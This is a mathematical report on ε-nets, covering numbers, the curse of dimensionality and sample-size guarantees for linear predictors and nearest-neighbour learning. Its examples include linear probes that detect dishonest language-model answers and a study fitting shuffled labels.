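# Covering arguments, the curse of dimensionality and learning from few points

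## Background: linear predictors, new inputs and nets

A linear predictor is a rule that multiplies each number in an input by a weight and adds up the results. Legendre and Gauss fitted such rules to astronomical measurements in the early 1800s, with more measurements than weights. Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when a rule fitted to known examples will also work on new ones. Its results for linear predictors apply most readily when examples far outnumber weights, but in much present-day work there are more weights than examples.

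Monitoring language models is one example. While a model such as Meta's Llama-3.3-70B writes an answer, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can record these and try to tell from the recording whether the answer is dishonest. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained detectors on 340 recordings of honest answers and a handful of dishonest ones, in some runs only one. Each recording is a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions. One of the detectors was a linear predictor, known in that field as a linear probe. If such a probe classifies all of its few hundred training recordings correctly, what does that guarantee about a new one?

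In this example the *input*, x, is a recording: a list of d numbers, with d = 8,192. Its *label*, y, is the verdict "honest" or "dishonest", and n is the number of labelled recordings available for training. The *weight vector* w is another list of d numbers, and the predictor's output is w·x, shorthand for w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … with one term for each of the d coordinates. Where labels are quantities, the output itself is the prediction. Where they are two classes, coded as +1 and −1, the prediction is the sign of the output. (A constant offset needs no special treatment: append to every input a coordinate that always equals 1.)

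*Noise* is the part of the label that the input does not determine. In the textbook model, also used in Sutherland's *Statistical Learning Theory* (2024), the label equals w\*·x plus a random Gaussian term, where w\* is the true weight vector. With two classes, noise means that some labels are wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which compares probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) created such noise by flipping up to half of the training labels, to imitate data from users, some of whom answer at random.

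*Training error* is the error on the n training points. Fitting procedures usually minimise an average error, most often the mean squared gap between output and label. Some arguments instead require bounding the largest gap, denoted τ.

The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the most its output can change per unit of distance its input moves. For a linear predictor, this is the length of the weight vector. The weights (3, 4) have length 5, so moving the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.5. When the constant is small, the output at one point is a good estimate of the outputs at nearby points.

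### More weights than points

A linear predictor is *overparameterised* when d is larger than n. "Few points" likewise means few compared with the dimension, even if the number itself is large. Probes are one example, and gene-activity studies provide others. *Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) uses tumour samples from 536 breast-cancer patients to predict the activity of one gene, BRCA1, from that of 17,322 others. The lasso, a fitting method that sets most weights to zero, kept 123 of them. *FINDER* (2025) uses an older collection of 190 tumour samples and 90 normal ones, with 16,063 genes measured in each, and reports that a linear boundary reliably separates the two groups.

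*RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the situation as common for probes on language models and gives a reason for counting points relative to d. It derives that, in an idealised model with Gaussian inputs, the accuracy of a logistic probe with a penalty on long weight vectors depends on n and d through the ratio n/d, once the penalty and the strength of the signal are fixed. The paper also tests a formula based on this theory on real activations, varying n while holding d constant within each setting. The formula tracked the measured accuracy well, with a median correlation of 0.90 over twelve settings at the most favourable penalty. Because d was constant, the test can hardly distinguish an effect of n/d from an effect of n alone, so the evidence for the ratio comes more from the derivation than from the experiment.

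An overparameterised linear classifier can fit its training data perfectly even when the labels are random, as Frank (2026) showed in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*. Frank gave language models 48 questions, half of them politically sensitive in China and half matched controls, and fitted a linear classifier to the activations, which have 4,096 dimensions in Qwen3-8B. The classifier got all 48 right. Frank then shuffled the labels at random 200 times, refitting the classifier each time. It still fitted all 48 shuffled labels at every layer from the third onward.

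Fitting n labels exactly with a linear predictor means solving n linear equations in d unknowns. When d is at least n and the inputs are linearly independent, a solution exists for any labels. A perfect fit to the training points is then no evidence that the predictor has found a real pattern.

However, when Frank held back a sixth of the questions for testing, classifiers trained on shuffled labels scored about 50%, which is chance, while those trained on the true labels scored between 73% and 100% across eight models. The percentages are rough because each held-back group had only eight questions, but the gap is wide and could not have been seen from the training error.

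If one weight vector fits the training points exactly and d exceeds n, infinitely many do. In Sutherland's example, one coordinate of the input is a person's height in metres and another is the same height in inches. To predict height in metres, a predictor can put a weight of 1 on the first coordinate and ignore the second, ignore the first and put a weight of 0.0254 on the second, or mix the two. These predictors all give the same answers as long as both coordinates are correct, but their answers differ if somebody starts leaving the inches blank. So it matters which solution the fitting procedure picks and which new inputs the predictor will be used on. Gradient descent on squared error, started from zero, picks the shortest weight vector.

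### Three meanings of "error on new inputs"

*Worst-case error* is the largest error over all inputs in a given set, such as a cube or a ball, regardless of how often each input occurs. The error is measured against the correct answer, which is w\*·x in the textbook model, not the noisy label, because the noise is unpredictable.

*Average error* is the expected error on an input drawn at random from a distribution, normally the one that produced the training points. Sutherland's notes call it the population loss, and remark that the data are not always independent draws from a single distribution, as is usually assumed. The *generalisation gap* is average error minus the mean error on the training points. The letter α denotes the largest average error, or gap, allowed. If error is measured against noisy labels, the noise sets a lower bound on average error.

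A predictor's average error and worst error can differ greatly. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, trained a small neural network to reproduce a wavy function of one variable from 1,000 sample points. Its average error was 0.0028, but its worst error was 0.19, nearly seventy times as large, in a region visible only by zooming in on the graph. For many purposes this wouldn't matter, but it would for a lock that uses face recognition, one of their examples, because an intruder can choose the input and has good reason to look for the bad region.

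The remaining possibility is *average error under another distribution*, where the predictor is trained on one source of inputs and used on another. This is called *covariate shift* if the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer for each input stays the same. Kantamneni and colleagues produced it, for instance, by changing the language of the prompts, or by training on historical figures and testing on cartoon characters.

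A change that improves one average can worsen the other. Tyagi and Heimersheim also trained spam detectors on emails and tested them on both further emails and text messages. They compared training sets with equal numbers of spam and legitimate emails against sets that kept all 1,750 legitimate ones. The results were averaged over their five best detectors, with a false-alarm rate of 1% on both emails and text messages. With 50 to 150 spam examples, the extra legitimate emails raised the share of spam caught by 1.5 percentage points on emails but lowered it by 5.9 points on text messages. These effects are modest, but testing on emails alone would have shown only the gain.

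An upper bound on the worst-case error over a set also bounds the average error under every distribution on that set, but a bound on the average under one distribution need not hold under others or in the worst case. Worst-case guarantees are therefore attractive, but they are also harder to obtain.

### Nets, covering and packing

An *ε-net* of a set is a subset such that every point of the set lies within distance ε of some point in the subset. Equivalently, the balls of radius ε centered at the points of the subset cover the whole set (Vershynin, 2025, *High-Dimensional Probability*). The *covering number* is the size of the smallest ε-net.

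For the line segment from 0 to 1 with ε = 0.1, the points 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 form a net, because each covers a length of 0.2 and together they cover the whole segment. Four points would cover a length of at most 0.8, so the covering number is 5.

In a square with sides of length 1, again with ε = 0.1, using the same five positions in both directions gives a grid of 25 points. This grid is not a net, because the point (0.2, 0.2) is about 0.14 away from each of the four grid points around it. Seven evenly spaced rows of seven also fall just short. Eight rows of eight form a net of 64 points, but it is not the smallest, since staggered rows need fewer points. Finding the exact covering number is often hard even for simple shapes. Vershynin draws a polygon covered by six discs and asks whether it is clear that five would not be enough.

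In d dimensions the count grows exponentially with d, and the name for this kind of growth is the *curse of dimensionality*.

The *packing number* of a set is the largest number of points that can be placed in it with every two more than ε apart. On the segment, with ε = 0.1, ten points fit (0, 0.11, 0.22 and so on up to 0.99), but eleven do not. One can also build a net by picking any point, then adding points more than ε away from all those already picked until no more can be added. Every remaining point must be within ε of a picked one, or it could have been added, so the picked points form a net. Mathematicians therefore often estimate either the covering number or the packing number, whichever is easier. They also work with the logarithm of the covering number, called the *metric entropy*, which in base 2 is roughly the number of bits needed to record a position in the set to within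 ε.

Some geometers require the points of an ε-net to be a minimum distance apart as well as to cover the set, but Vershynin's definition has no such condition. A more serious source of confusion is that in 1987 David Haussler and Emo Welzl used "ε-net" for a different object that is also common in learning theory. Their definition starts from a probability distribution and a family of regions, and ε is a probability instead of a distance. A set of points is a *Haussler–Welzl ε-net* if it meets every region in the family whose probability is at least ε. For example, eight well-placed points meet every upright rectangle that takes up a quarter or more of the unit square, but they are a poor net in the distance sense because parts of the square lie more than 0.2 away from all eight. The Haussler–Welzl object is useful for classifiers because a region can be the set of inputs that a classifier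 gets wrong. In this report, "ε-net" with no further label means the distance version.

### Covering inputs and covering predictors

With linear predictors, one might want to cover either the set of inputs or the set of weight vectors. The two are easy to confuse because an input and a weight vector are both lists of d numbers. In one dimension, suppose inputs and weights both range from 0 to 1. The points 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are then a net of the inputs, giving five places at which to take a measurement. The same five numbers are also a net of the weights, where they are the slopes of five lines through the origin. Every line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays within 0.1 of one of these five over the whole range of inputs.

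In an argument that covers the inputs, the training inputs themselves must form the net, so that every new input in the covered set lies within ε of a training input. If the predictor is accurate at the training inputs, and neither its output nor the correct answer can change much over a distance ε, then the predictor must be nearly accurate at the new input too. This limits the worst-case error over the covered set, wherever the new input came from, but it requires collecting and labeling every point of the net.

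When a net covers the predictors, its points are weight vectors, which nobody has to collect or label. The net replaces infinitely many predictors with a finite list of representatives, and a large enough random sample of inputs will, with high probability, give a fair estimate of the average error of every representative at once. The number of labelled examples needed depends on the logarithm of the net's size, so a net far too large to write down can still be useful. However, the conclusion concerns the generalisation gap, so it applies only to average error under the distribution that supplied the sample, which for a spam filter is the distribution of its training emails.

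## Covering the inputs: the net argument and its exponential price (1950s and 1960s)

In the mid-1950s Andrei Kolmogorov was studying whether every function of three or more variables can be built from functions of fewer variables, a question closely related to David Hilbert's thirteenth problem. To study this, he needed to compare the sizes of infinite sets of functions. His measure was metric entropy in base 2, which he called ε-entropy. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, he drew on information theory in defining it. Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov (1959) set out the theory in the 84-page paper *ε-entropy and ε-capacity of sets in function spaces*.

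The phrase "curse of dimensionality" dates from the same years. Richard Bellman, the founder of dynamic programming (a method of solving a large optimisation problem by solving smaller ones), used it in the preface to a 1956 technical report. *The Curse of Dimensionality* (Ellis, 2024) quotes the preface. Bellman was thinking of searches that try every point of a grid. On a cube with sides of length 1, a grid with spacing 1/10 has about 10¹⁰ points in 10 dimensions and 10²⁰ in 20, so such a search soon becomes infeasible.

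Many mathematicians now use "curse of dimensionality" more strictly. In the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Curse of dimension* entry, a problem suffers from the curse only if the work needed to solve it grows exponentially with dimension for every possible algorithm, and convex optimisation is an exception. Fitting a linear predictor by least squares is a convex problem, so computing the weights is not the difficulty here. The net argument concerns the number of labelled points. It is only one way to prove a guarantee, so learning may not need exponentially many points even though the argument does.

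### When the correct answer changes gradually

Let f(x) be the correct answer for input x, and suppose f has Lipschitz constant L. Let ŵ be the weight vector that the fitting procedure found, and ‖ŵ‖ its length. Suppose the training inputs form an ε-net of the set of inputs that matter, and that the prediction at each training input is within τ of the correct answer.

Now take any new input x in the set. Some training input, say xᵢ, lies within ε of it. Getting from the prediction at x to the correct answer at x takes three steps:

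- The prediction at x differs from the prediction at xᵢ by at most ‖ŵ‖ε, because ‖ŵ‖ is the predictor's Lipschitz constant.
- The prediction at xᵢ differs from the correct answer there by at most τ.
- The correct answer at xᵢ differs from the correct answer at x by at most Lε.

By the triangle inequality, the total difference is at most the sum of the three:

|ŵ·x − f(x)| ≤ τ + (‖ŵ‖ + L)ε.

With ‖ŵ‖ = L = 1 and τ = ε = 0.1, the error is at most 0.3 everywhere in the set. If both Lipschitz constants are 5, the bound rises to 1.1, and reducing it to 0.3 again would require a net with ε = 0.02. The argument uses the predictor's linear form only to find its Lipschitz constant, so it also works for any other predictor whose Lipschitz constant is known. Roch and Lin (2021), in *Lecture 18*, use the same step to show that the largest value of a random function is at most its largest value on the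 net plus L times ε.

Here τ measures the predictor's distance from the correct answers, which may differ from the labels. If each label can be wrong by up to 0.2, a predictor that reproduces the labels exactly may still have τ = 0.2.

Without further assumptions on f, nobody can improve this bound in general. Suppose that f(x) is L times the distance from x to the nearest training input. Then every training label is 0, and the predictor with all weights zero fits them with τ = 0. At a point whose nearest training input is ε away, f equals Lε but the predictor outputs 0, so its error is Lε. Any other learner would have received the same zero labels, and lower bounds that apply to every learner of Lipschitz functions start from this fact.

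Classifiers, such as the probe for dishonest answers, need a slightly different version of the argument. The *margin* is the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest correctly classified training input. Suppose a classifier gets every training input right with a margin larger than ε, and inputs from different classes are always more than ε apart. A new input within ε of a training input then belongs to the same class and lies on the same side of the boundary, so the classifier gets it right. The classifier therefore makes no mistakes anywhere in the covered set.

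### When the correct answer is linear

If the correct answer is w\*·x, a much coarser net is enough. Let v = ŵ − w\*, so the error at x is v·x. Suppose the training inputs form an ε-net of the unit ball (all inputs of length at most 1), with ε below 1, and the error at each of them is at most τ in size.

The largest error over the whole ball is ‖v‖. It occurs at the point u of length 1 that lies in the direction of v. The net contains some xᵢ within ε of u, and therefore

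‖v‖ = v·u = v·xᵢ + v·(u − xᵢ) ≤ τ + ε‖v‖.

The unknown ‖v‖ now appears on both sides. Collecting it on the left gives

‖v‖ ≤ τ/(1 − ε).

Vershynin proves this for matrices in *Random Matrices II*, and Chen and Jiang (2020) also prove it. The result covers weight vectors because a weight vector is a matrix with a single row.

With ε = 0.5, the error anywhere in the ball is at most twice the largest training error, or 0.2 for τ = 0.1. The Lipschitz bound for the same net, with both constants equal to 1, is 1.1, which is useless because the correct answers never exceed 1 in size. The new bound is smaller because the error v·x is a linear function. Its slope equals its largest value on the ball, so it cannot be steep without being large at some point of the net. The bound does not depend on the lengths of ŵ and w\*, and it shrinks to zero with τ even if ε stays at 0.5.

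### How many points a net needs

Comparing volumes gives both a lower and an upper limit on the size of a net. The comparison uses only the fact that multiplying the radius of a d-dimensional ball by r multiplies its volume by rᵈ.

For the lower limit, suppose N points form an ε-net of the unit ball. The N balls of radius ε around them cover the unit ball, so their volumes add up to at least its volume. Each has εᵈ times the volume of the unit ball, so N·εᵈ ≥ 1, or N ≥ (1/ε)ᵈ.

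For the upper limit, pick points in the unit ball that are more than ε apart until no more will fit. These points form an ε-net, as explained earlier. Draw a ball of radius ε/2 around each of the N points. These balls do not overlap, and all lie inside a ball of radius 1 + ε/2. Comparing volumes gives N·(ε/2)ᵈ ≤ (1 + ε/2)ᵈ, or N ≤ (1 + 2/ε)ᵈ.

The smallest net therefore has between (1/ε)ᵈ and (1 + 2/ε)ᵈ points:

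| Dimension d | Radius ε | Every net has at least | The smallest net has at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 100 | 441 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10¹⁰ | 1.7 × 10¹³ |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 7.9 × 10⁶⁹ |
| 8,192 | 0.5 | 10²⁴⁶⁶ | 10⁵⁷²⁶ |

Labelling 10¹⁰ inputs at one per second would take more than 300 years. The last row is the dimension of the recordings from Llama-3.3-70B, for which Tyagi and Heimersheim had a few hundred inputs. The two limits are far apart, but both grow exponentially with d for any fixed ε below 1. The gap looks smaller on the logarithmic scale of metric entropy, where recording a position in the 100-dimensional ball with ε = 0.5 takes between 100 and roughly 230 bits.

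The shape of the input set also matters. Chen and Wang (2022), in *Random Process and Metric Entropy*, compare the ball with a cube in which every coordinate runs from −1 to 1. The cube's corners are √d away from its centre. In 100 dimensions, with ε = 0.5, the volume comparison shows that the cube needs at least about 7 × 10⁹⁹ points, compared with about 10³⁰ for the ball.

Some other sets need far smaller nets. If the absolute values of each input's coordinates add up to at most 1, the inputs lie in a diamond-shaped region with 2d corners. A theorem in Vershynin's book implies that every point of this region lies within 1/√k of the average of some k corners, where the same corner may appear more than once. The averages of four corners therefore form a net with ε = 0.5, and there are at most (2d)⁴ of them. For d = 100 this is 1.6 billion, which is still a lot of points to label, but for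 fixed ε the number grows only as a power of d.

### Random inputs leave holes

These counts assume that we can choose the best position for every point. Training inputs usually arrive at random, and random points cover the input set less efficiently. The same thing happens in the coupon collector's problem, in which a person buys packets with random coupons until the set is complete. Most of the last purchases are duplicates, and with M equally likely coupons, the complete set takes about M·ln M purchases. Similarly, if we divide the input set into M cells of equal volume, we need about M·ln M random points to get one in every cell. For M = 10¹⁰, that is 23 times as many points as cells.

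When N points are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, every place on the circle is within π/N of its nearest point, measured along the circle. When the points are random, the largest distance from any place to its nearest point is about π·ln N/N on average, which is about seven times as far for a thousand points. *Random Point Sets on the Sphere* (2015) proposed a similar formula for spheres of any dimension d. Reznikov and Saff proved it in *The covering radius of randomly distributed points on a manifold* (2015), and showed that a constant times ε⁻ᵈ·log(1/ε) random points form an ε-net with high probability. Their results describe the limit as ε shrinks and the dimension stays fixed, so they don't give reliable numbers for a sample of ordinary size in 100 dimensions.

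Many of the extra points are needed to fill the last few holes. *Minimal dispersion on the sphere* (2025) describes constructions that start with random points and then add well-separated ones to fill the gaps. It also cites a result by Hoehner and Kur that in high dimensions random points cover *most* of the sphere about as efficiently as any arrangement could. The remaining holes may hardly affect the average error, but the largest error may occur in one of them.

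All this assumes that the draws are spread evenly over the set. Reznikov and Saff give a simple example where they aren't. The set is the segment from 0 to 1 together with the isolated point 2, and all the draws come from the segment. However large the sample, no training point will be closer than 1 to the isolated point. The same problem arises with a rare kind of input that the training source never produces.

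They also compare ε-nets with a kind of Haussler–Welzl net, which must have a point in every ball whose *probability* is at least ε. On a sphere the smallest such net has about 1/ε points, up to a constant, with no d in the exponent. But in high dimensions even a ball of modest probability is very large, so knowing that every such ball contains a training point gives little information about what happens close to a new input. On the unit sphere in 100 dimensions, for example, a ball needs a radius of about 1.24 to contain even 1% of the surface.

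Ordinary samples are far too small to cover a high-dimensional sphere. The squared distance between two points x and u on the unit sphere in d dimensions is 2 − 2x·u. The textbook chapter *Curses, Blessings, and Surprises in High Dimensions* shows that if x is random, (x·u)² averages 1/d. The squares of a unit vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d. In 100 dimensions, x·u is therefore typically around 0.1 in size, and most pairs of points are about √2, or 1.41, apart.

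Suppose the training set is a million random points on this sphere, and a new random point arrives. The largest of the million values of x·u is typically about 0.46, so the nearest training point is at distance √(2 − 0.92), or about 1.04. The centre of the ball, at distance 1, is closer to the new point than any training point is. By the exact formula for the area of a spherical cap, it would take about 3 × 10³² training points to expect one within 0.5 of the new point. The bound τ/(1 − ε) requires ε to be below 1, so a million random points give no guarantee by this argument.

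### How little a linear rule needs

If the correct answer is linear, however, most of this effort is unnecessary. Take d training inputs of length 1 at right angles to one another (*orthonormal* inputs), for instance the d coordinate directions, and suppose again that the error at each is at most τ. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of v is the sum of its squared components along these directions:

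‖v‖² = (v·x₁)² + … + (v·x_d)² ≤ d·τ².

So ‖v‖ ≤ √d·τ, which bounds the error everywhere in the unit ball. The factor √d cannot be improved for these inputs, because every component of v could equal τ.

In 100 dimensions, 100 orthonormal inputs guarantee an error of at most 10τ. A net with ε = 0.5 lowers this bound by a factor of five, to 2τ, but needs at least 10³⁰ inputs. Reducing the training error on the original 100 inputs from τ to τ/5 gives the same guarantee. Even a net with ε = 0.9, which guarantees only 10τ, needs at least 37,000 points.

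The net argument is wasteful because it checks every part of the ball separately. A linear function has only d unknown weights, so measurements in d independent directions determine them all. Measurements at one end of the ball also limit the error at the other end.

Could a cleverer arrangement of a moderate number of inputs remove the factor √d? It could not, by another theorem in Vershynin's book. Suppose that there are N training inputs of length 1, and consider the solid whose corners are these inputs and their negatives. Let r be the radius of the largest ball around the origin that fits inside it. The longest v that has error at most τ on every input then has length exactly τ/r, so a good guarantee requires a solid that contains a large ball. The theorem puts a limit on the volume of a solid with few corners, and it follows that r is at most 3√(ln(2N)/d). Whatever the arrangement,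 some v with errors no larger than τ on the training inputs therefore has length at least

(τ/3)·√(d/ln(2N)).

To bring this down to 2τ, N must be at least about half of e^(d/36). The constant is too weak for this bound to be informative in 100 dimensions, where it gives only 8 points, but in 8,192 dimensions it gives more than 10⁹⁸. A worst-case guarantee that does not deteriorate with dimension therefore requires exponentially many inputs, even for a linear rule, while one that deteriorates only as √d requires just d.

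Orthonormal inputs are a favourable case. If two inputs point in nearly the same direction, they provide little information about the direction in which they differ. For example, if two inputs of length 1 in the plane are 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) apart, a weight vector can be wrong by only τ at each of them and still be wrong by about 20τ elsewhere on the unit circle. For two inputs at right angles, the error elsewhere is at most 1.4τ.

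Random inputs mostly avoid this problem once there are enough of them. Chen and Jiang prove that when n is a sufficiently large multiple of d, a random set of inputs measures every direction about equally well. Their proof uses a net of up to 17ᵈ points, but these points don't need labels, just as the points in a net of weight vectors don't. With 400 random inputs of length 1 in 100 dimensions, the error of a linear rule is at most roughly 20τ anywhere in the ball, even though 400 points form a worse net than the million above.

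### Fewer points than dimensions

With n below d the situation changes completely. The n training inputs span a space of at most n dimensions, so there is at least one direction u, of length 1, at right angles to all of them. Adding any multiple of u to the weight vector leaves every training output unchanged:

(ŵ + c·u)·xᵢ = ŵ·xᵢ + c·(u·xᵢ) = ŵ·xᵢ.

At the input u, however, the output changes by c. For example, if the only training inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), they determine the first two weights but not the third. A probe trained on 341 recordings in 8,192 dimensions has at least 7,851 such directions, all mutually perpendicular.

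Choosing a different learning method does not help. The true weights could be either w\* + c·u or w\* − c·u. Both produce the same labels at every training input, so a learner cannot tell them apart, but their correct answers at the input u differ by 2c. Whatever the learner predicts there, it is off by at least c for one of the two. Since c can be arbitrarily large, there is no finite worst-case guarantee over the unit ball, even with noise-free labels and zero training error.

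This is consistent with the net argument. The distance from u to a training input xᵢ is √(1 + ‖xᵢ‖²), which is at least 1. Fewer than d inputs therefore cannot form an ε-net of the unit ball with ε below 1, so the bound τ/(1 − ε) does not apply.

Sparse coverage and undetermined directions are easy to confuse. *Curses, Blessings, and Surprises in High Dimensions* has an example with five pictures of cars and five of bicycles. A linear classifier that uses only the amount of red in each picture is unlikely to separate them, so one adds features until it does. The chapter warns that such a classifier may fail badly on new pictures, because the density of the training data falls exponentially as features are added. It may indeed fail, but mainly because a linear classifier with ten or more features can generally separate the ten pictures whatever their labels, as with Frank's shuffled labels.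 The 400 random inputs in 100 dimensions were also extremely sparse, yet they determined a linear rule well because there were more inputs than weights.

Any guarantee when n is below d requires a further assumption, such as a bound B on the length ‖w\*‖ of the true weight vector. This bound alone helps little in the worst case. Some unit vector u is orthogonal to every training input, so if all the labels are 0, the true weight vector could be B·u or −B·u, and no method can guarantee an error below B at u. Predicting 0 for every input guarantees an error of at most B at u without any training data.

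The assumption is more useful when combined with one about the inputs. Suppose the labels are free of noise and the fitting procedure picks the shortest weight vector that fits them. This vector is w\* with its undetermined part removed. The error on a new input x can then come only from the part of x at right angles to all the training inputs, and it is at most B times the length of that part. If new inputs were spread evenly over the sphere in 8,192 dimensions, 341 training recordings would account for only about 4% of a new input's squared length on average, and the bound would be nearly useless. But if the recordings vary mainly in a few hundred directions that the training set already covers, the part of a new recording at right angles to the training inputs may be small, and so may the error.

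## When the price is unavoidable, and which dimension it depends on (1967 onward)

A linear rule needs far fewer points than a net because it has only d unknown weights. Often, though, nobody knows the form of the correct answer, only that similar inputs have similar answers. The simplest learner for this situation is *nearest-neighbour prediction*, which gives a new input the label of the closest training input. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, trace the idea to Alhazen's *Book of Optics* from the early 11th century. Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges began its mathematical analysis in two unpublished reports from 1951 and 1952.

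In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart compared nearest-neighbour classification with the best possible classifier, which knows how probable each label is at each input. Suppose that at every input one of two labels has probability 0.9. The best classifier always picks that label and is wrong 10% of the time. With enough training points, the nearest neighbour is so close to the new point that their labels have almost the same probabilities. The two labels then disagree with probability of about 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. For any problem with two labels, if the best possible error is R, the nearest neighbour's error approaches a limit of at most 2R(1 − R), which is less than twice the best possible error.

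Taking a vote among the k nearest neighbours, or averaging their labels, removes even this penalty. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that the error of such a vote approaches the best possible under every distribution, provided k grows without limit while k/n shrinks to zero. Neither theorem gives the number of points needed.

Chen and Shah prove a guarantee for the error at a given new input. Suppose that labels lie between 0 and 1, the correct answer has Lipschitz constant 1, and we want an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability. Their theorem then requires about 880 neighbours within 0.05 of the new input. If the inputs are spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, it takes about 7 × 10¹⁵ training points to supply that many. The theorem leaves open whether a better learner could manage with far fewer.

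### Bumps of unknown sign

A standard construction shows that the number of points needed grows exponentially with the dimension d, whatever learner is used. Cut each side of the cube into m equal parts, which gives mᵈ small cells, and toss a coin for each cell. On heads, let the correct answer at x be L times the distance from x to the nearest wall of its cell. On tails, let it be minus that amount. Each cell then contains an upward or downward bump of height L/(2m) at its centre. The function is zero on all the walls, so neighbouring bumps join continuously, and its Lipschitz constant is L.

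A learner now receives n training inputs with exact answers. In a cell without a training input, the data would have been the same if the coin had landed the other way. Suppose the bump has size b at a new input in that cell, and the learner predicts p. The average squared error over the two signs is

½(p − b)² + ½(p + b)² = p² + b².

The best choice is therefore p = 0, which gives a loss of b². If n is half the number of cells, at least half the cells contain no training input, and the learner's average loss in each of those cells is at least b². Some fixed pattern of signs must give a loss at least as large as the average over all patterns, so the learner fails on that pattern even though the function does not depend on the training inputs.

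The squared error b² is proportional to (L/m)². To halve the typical error, the learner must handle bumps half as high, and there are 2ᵈ times as many.

Noise makes matters worse. Suppose each label includes a random Gaussian term of variance 1. One visit to a cell then reveals little about a bump whose height is around 1/m, and the learner needs about m² visits to tell up from down. Multiplying by the number of cells gives n of order mᵈ⁺², for a squared error of order 1/m². In terms of n, the squared error is of order

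n^(−2/(2+d)).

Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, proved that this is the best possible rate for Lipschitz targets. A *nonparametric* method assumes no formula with a fixed number of unknowns. *Multi-Observation Regression* (2018) explains how the Lipschitz case follows from the general theorem. Its explanation also uses functions indexed by strings of zeros and ones, with one digit per bump.

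For a squared error of 0.01, m is 10. Ignoring constant factors, ten dimensions then require 10¹⁰ cells with 100 points each, or 10¹² points in total, and 100 dimensions require 10¹⁰² points.

Averaging over nearest neighbours achieves the same rate. With k neighbours, the noise contributes about 1/k to the squared error. The distance to the neighbours contributes about (k/n)^(2/d), because a ball containing a fraction k/n of the inputs has a radius of about (k/n)^(1/d). The two contributions are equal at k = n^(2/(2+d)). For 10¹² points in ten dimensions, this gives k = 100, the same as the number of visits per cell.

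Smoother targets take fewer points to learn. If the target has s derivatives, Stone's theorem gives a squared error of order n^(−2s/(2s+d)), so a squared error of 0.01 takes about 10^(2+d/s) points. In 100 dimensions, that is 10¹² points with ten derivatives and 10¹⁰² with one. The theorem also covers the largest error over the set, which takes more points by only a logarithmic factor. For a Lipschitz target in ten dimensions, reducing the largest error to 0.1 takes roughly 30 times as many points as reducing the average squared error to 0.01.

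### What the constants hide

Constant factors that depend on d can change a bound enormously. *The sample complexity of level set approximation* (2020) uses bumps to prove a lower bound for a related problem, locating the inputs at which an unknown function takes a given value. For Lipschitz constant 1 and permitted error 0.1, the bound is 10ᵈ multiplied by a constant, which is (1/(12d))ᵈ with smooth bumps and improves to (1/8)ᵈ with pointed ones. Even the improved bound shows only that a learner needs about 9 points in ten dimensions, but in 100 dimensions it rises to about 5 billion.

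Average error is harder still to bound from below, because in high dimension most of a cell lies close to its walls. In ten dimensions, the average squared height of the bumps is only 1/66 of the squared peak. With ten cells per side, a learner that predicts 0 everywhere reaches an average squared error of 0.01 only when L is about 16. The figure of 10¹² therefore describes a rate of growth, not a count for any particular function.

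Bizeul and Klartag (2025), in *Entropy and Learning of Lipschitz Functions under Log-Concave Measures*, show how much this can matter. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian and the correct answer has Lipschitz constant 1. The best constant prediction then has an average squared error of at most 1 in any dimension. The best polynomial of degree m has error at most 1/(m + 1), so the best linear predictor with an offset has error at most 1/2. About d^(c/α) noisy data points are enough to fit a polynomial with average squared error at most α, where d is the dimension and c is a constant.

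For fixed α this is not exponential in d, so the curse disappears for rough approximations. It returns when α is small, because halving α squares the number of points. With c = 1, d = 100 and α = 0.01, the formula gives 10²⁰⁰. Bizeul and Klartag also prove a matching lower bound for samples up to a certain size, so no other method does much better within that range. These results are consistent with Stone's theorem, in which d is fixed while n grows without limit.

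### Dimension without coordinates

So far d has meant the number of coordinates, but rewriting the inputs can change that number. For example, alternating the digits of the coordinates 0.12 and 0.34 merges them into the single number 0.1324 without losing any information. Pestov (2011), in *Is the k-NN classifier in high dimensions affected by the curse of dimensionality?*, proves that similar recodings reduce any classification problem to one dimension while nearest-neighbour voting still approaches the best possible error.

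This doesn't save any data, because the recoding destroys smoothness. Fixing the first digit of all d original coordinates requires fixing the first d digits of the merged number, which can be done in 10ᵈ ways. The number of points needed depends on the distances over which the correct answer stays nearly constant, and on how many regions of that size the inputs occupy.

Ulrike von Luxburg and Olivier Bousquet (2004) made this precise in *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, using only a distance between every two inputs and no coordinates. Their bound on the generalisation gap uses the metric entropy of the Lipschitz functions on the input set, which is roughly the covering number of the input set. This entropy cannot be much smaller, because bumps on N cells have 2ᴺ patterns of signs, and recording which function is correct takes N bits. If the inputs lie on a curve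 or a thin sheet inside a space of 8,192 dimensions, N is the number of small balls needed to cover the curve or sheet, and the other dimensions do not increase it.

A set has *doubling dimension* d₀ if any ball in it can be covered by 2^d₀ balls of half the radius. A line segment needs two such balls, so its doubling dimension is 1, however many coordinates the surrounding space has. *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Kpotufe, 2011) uses a version for probability distributions, in which halving a ball's radius divides its probability by at most about 2^d₀.

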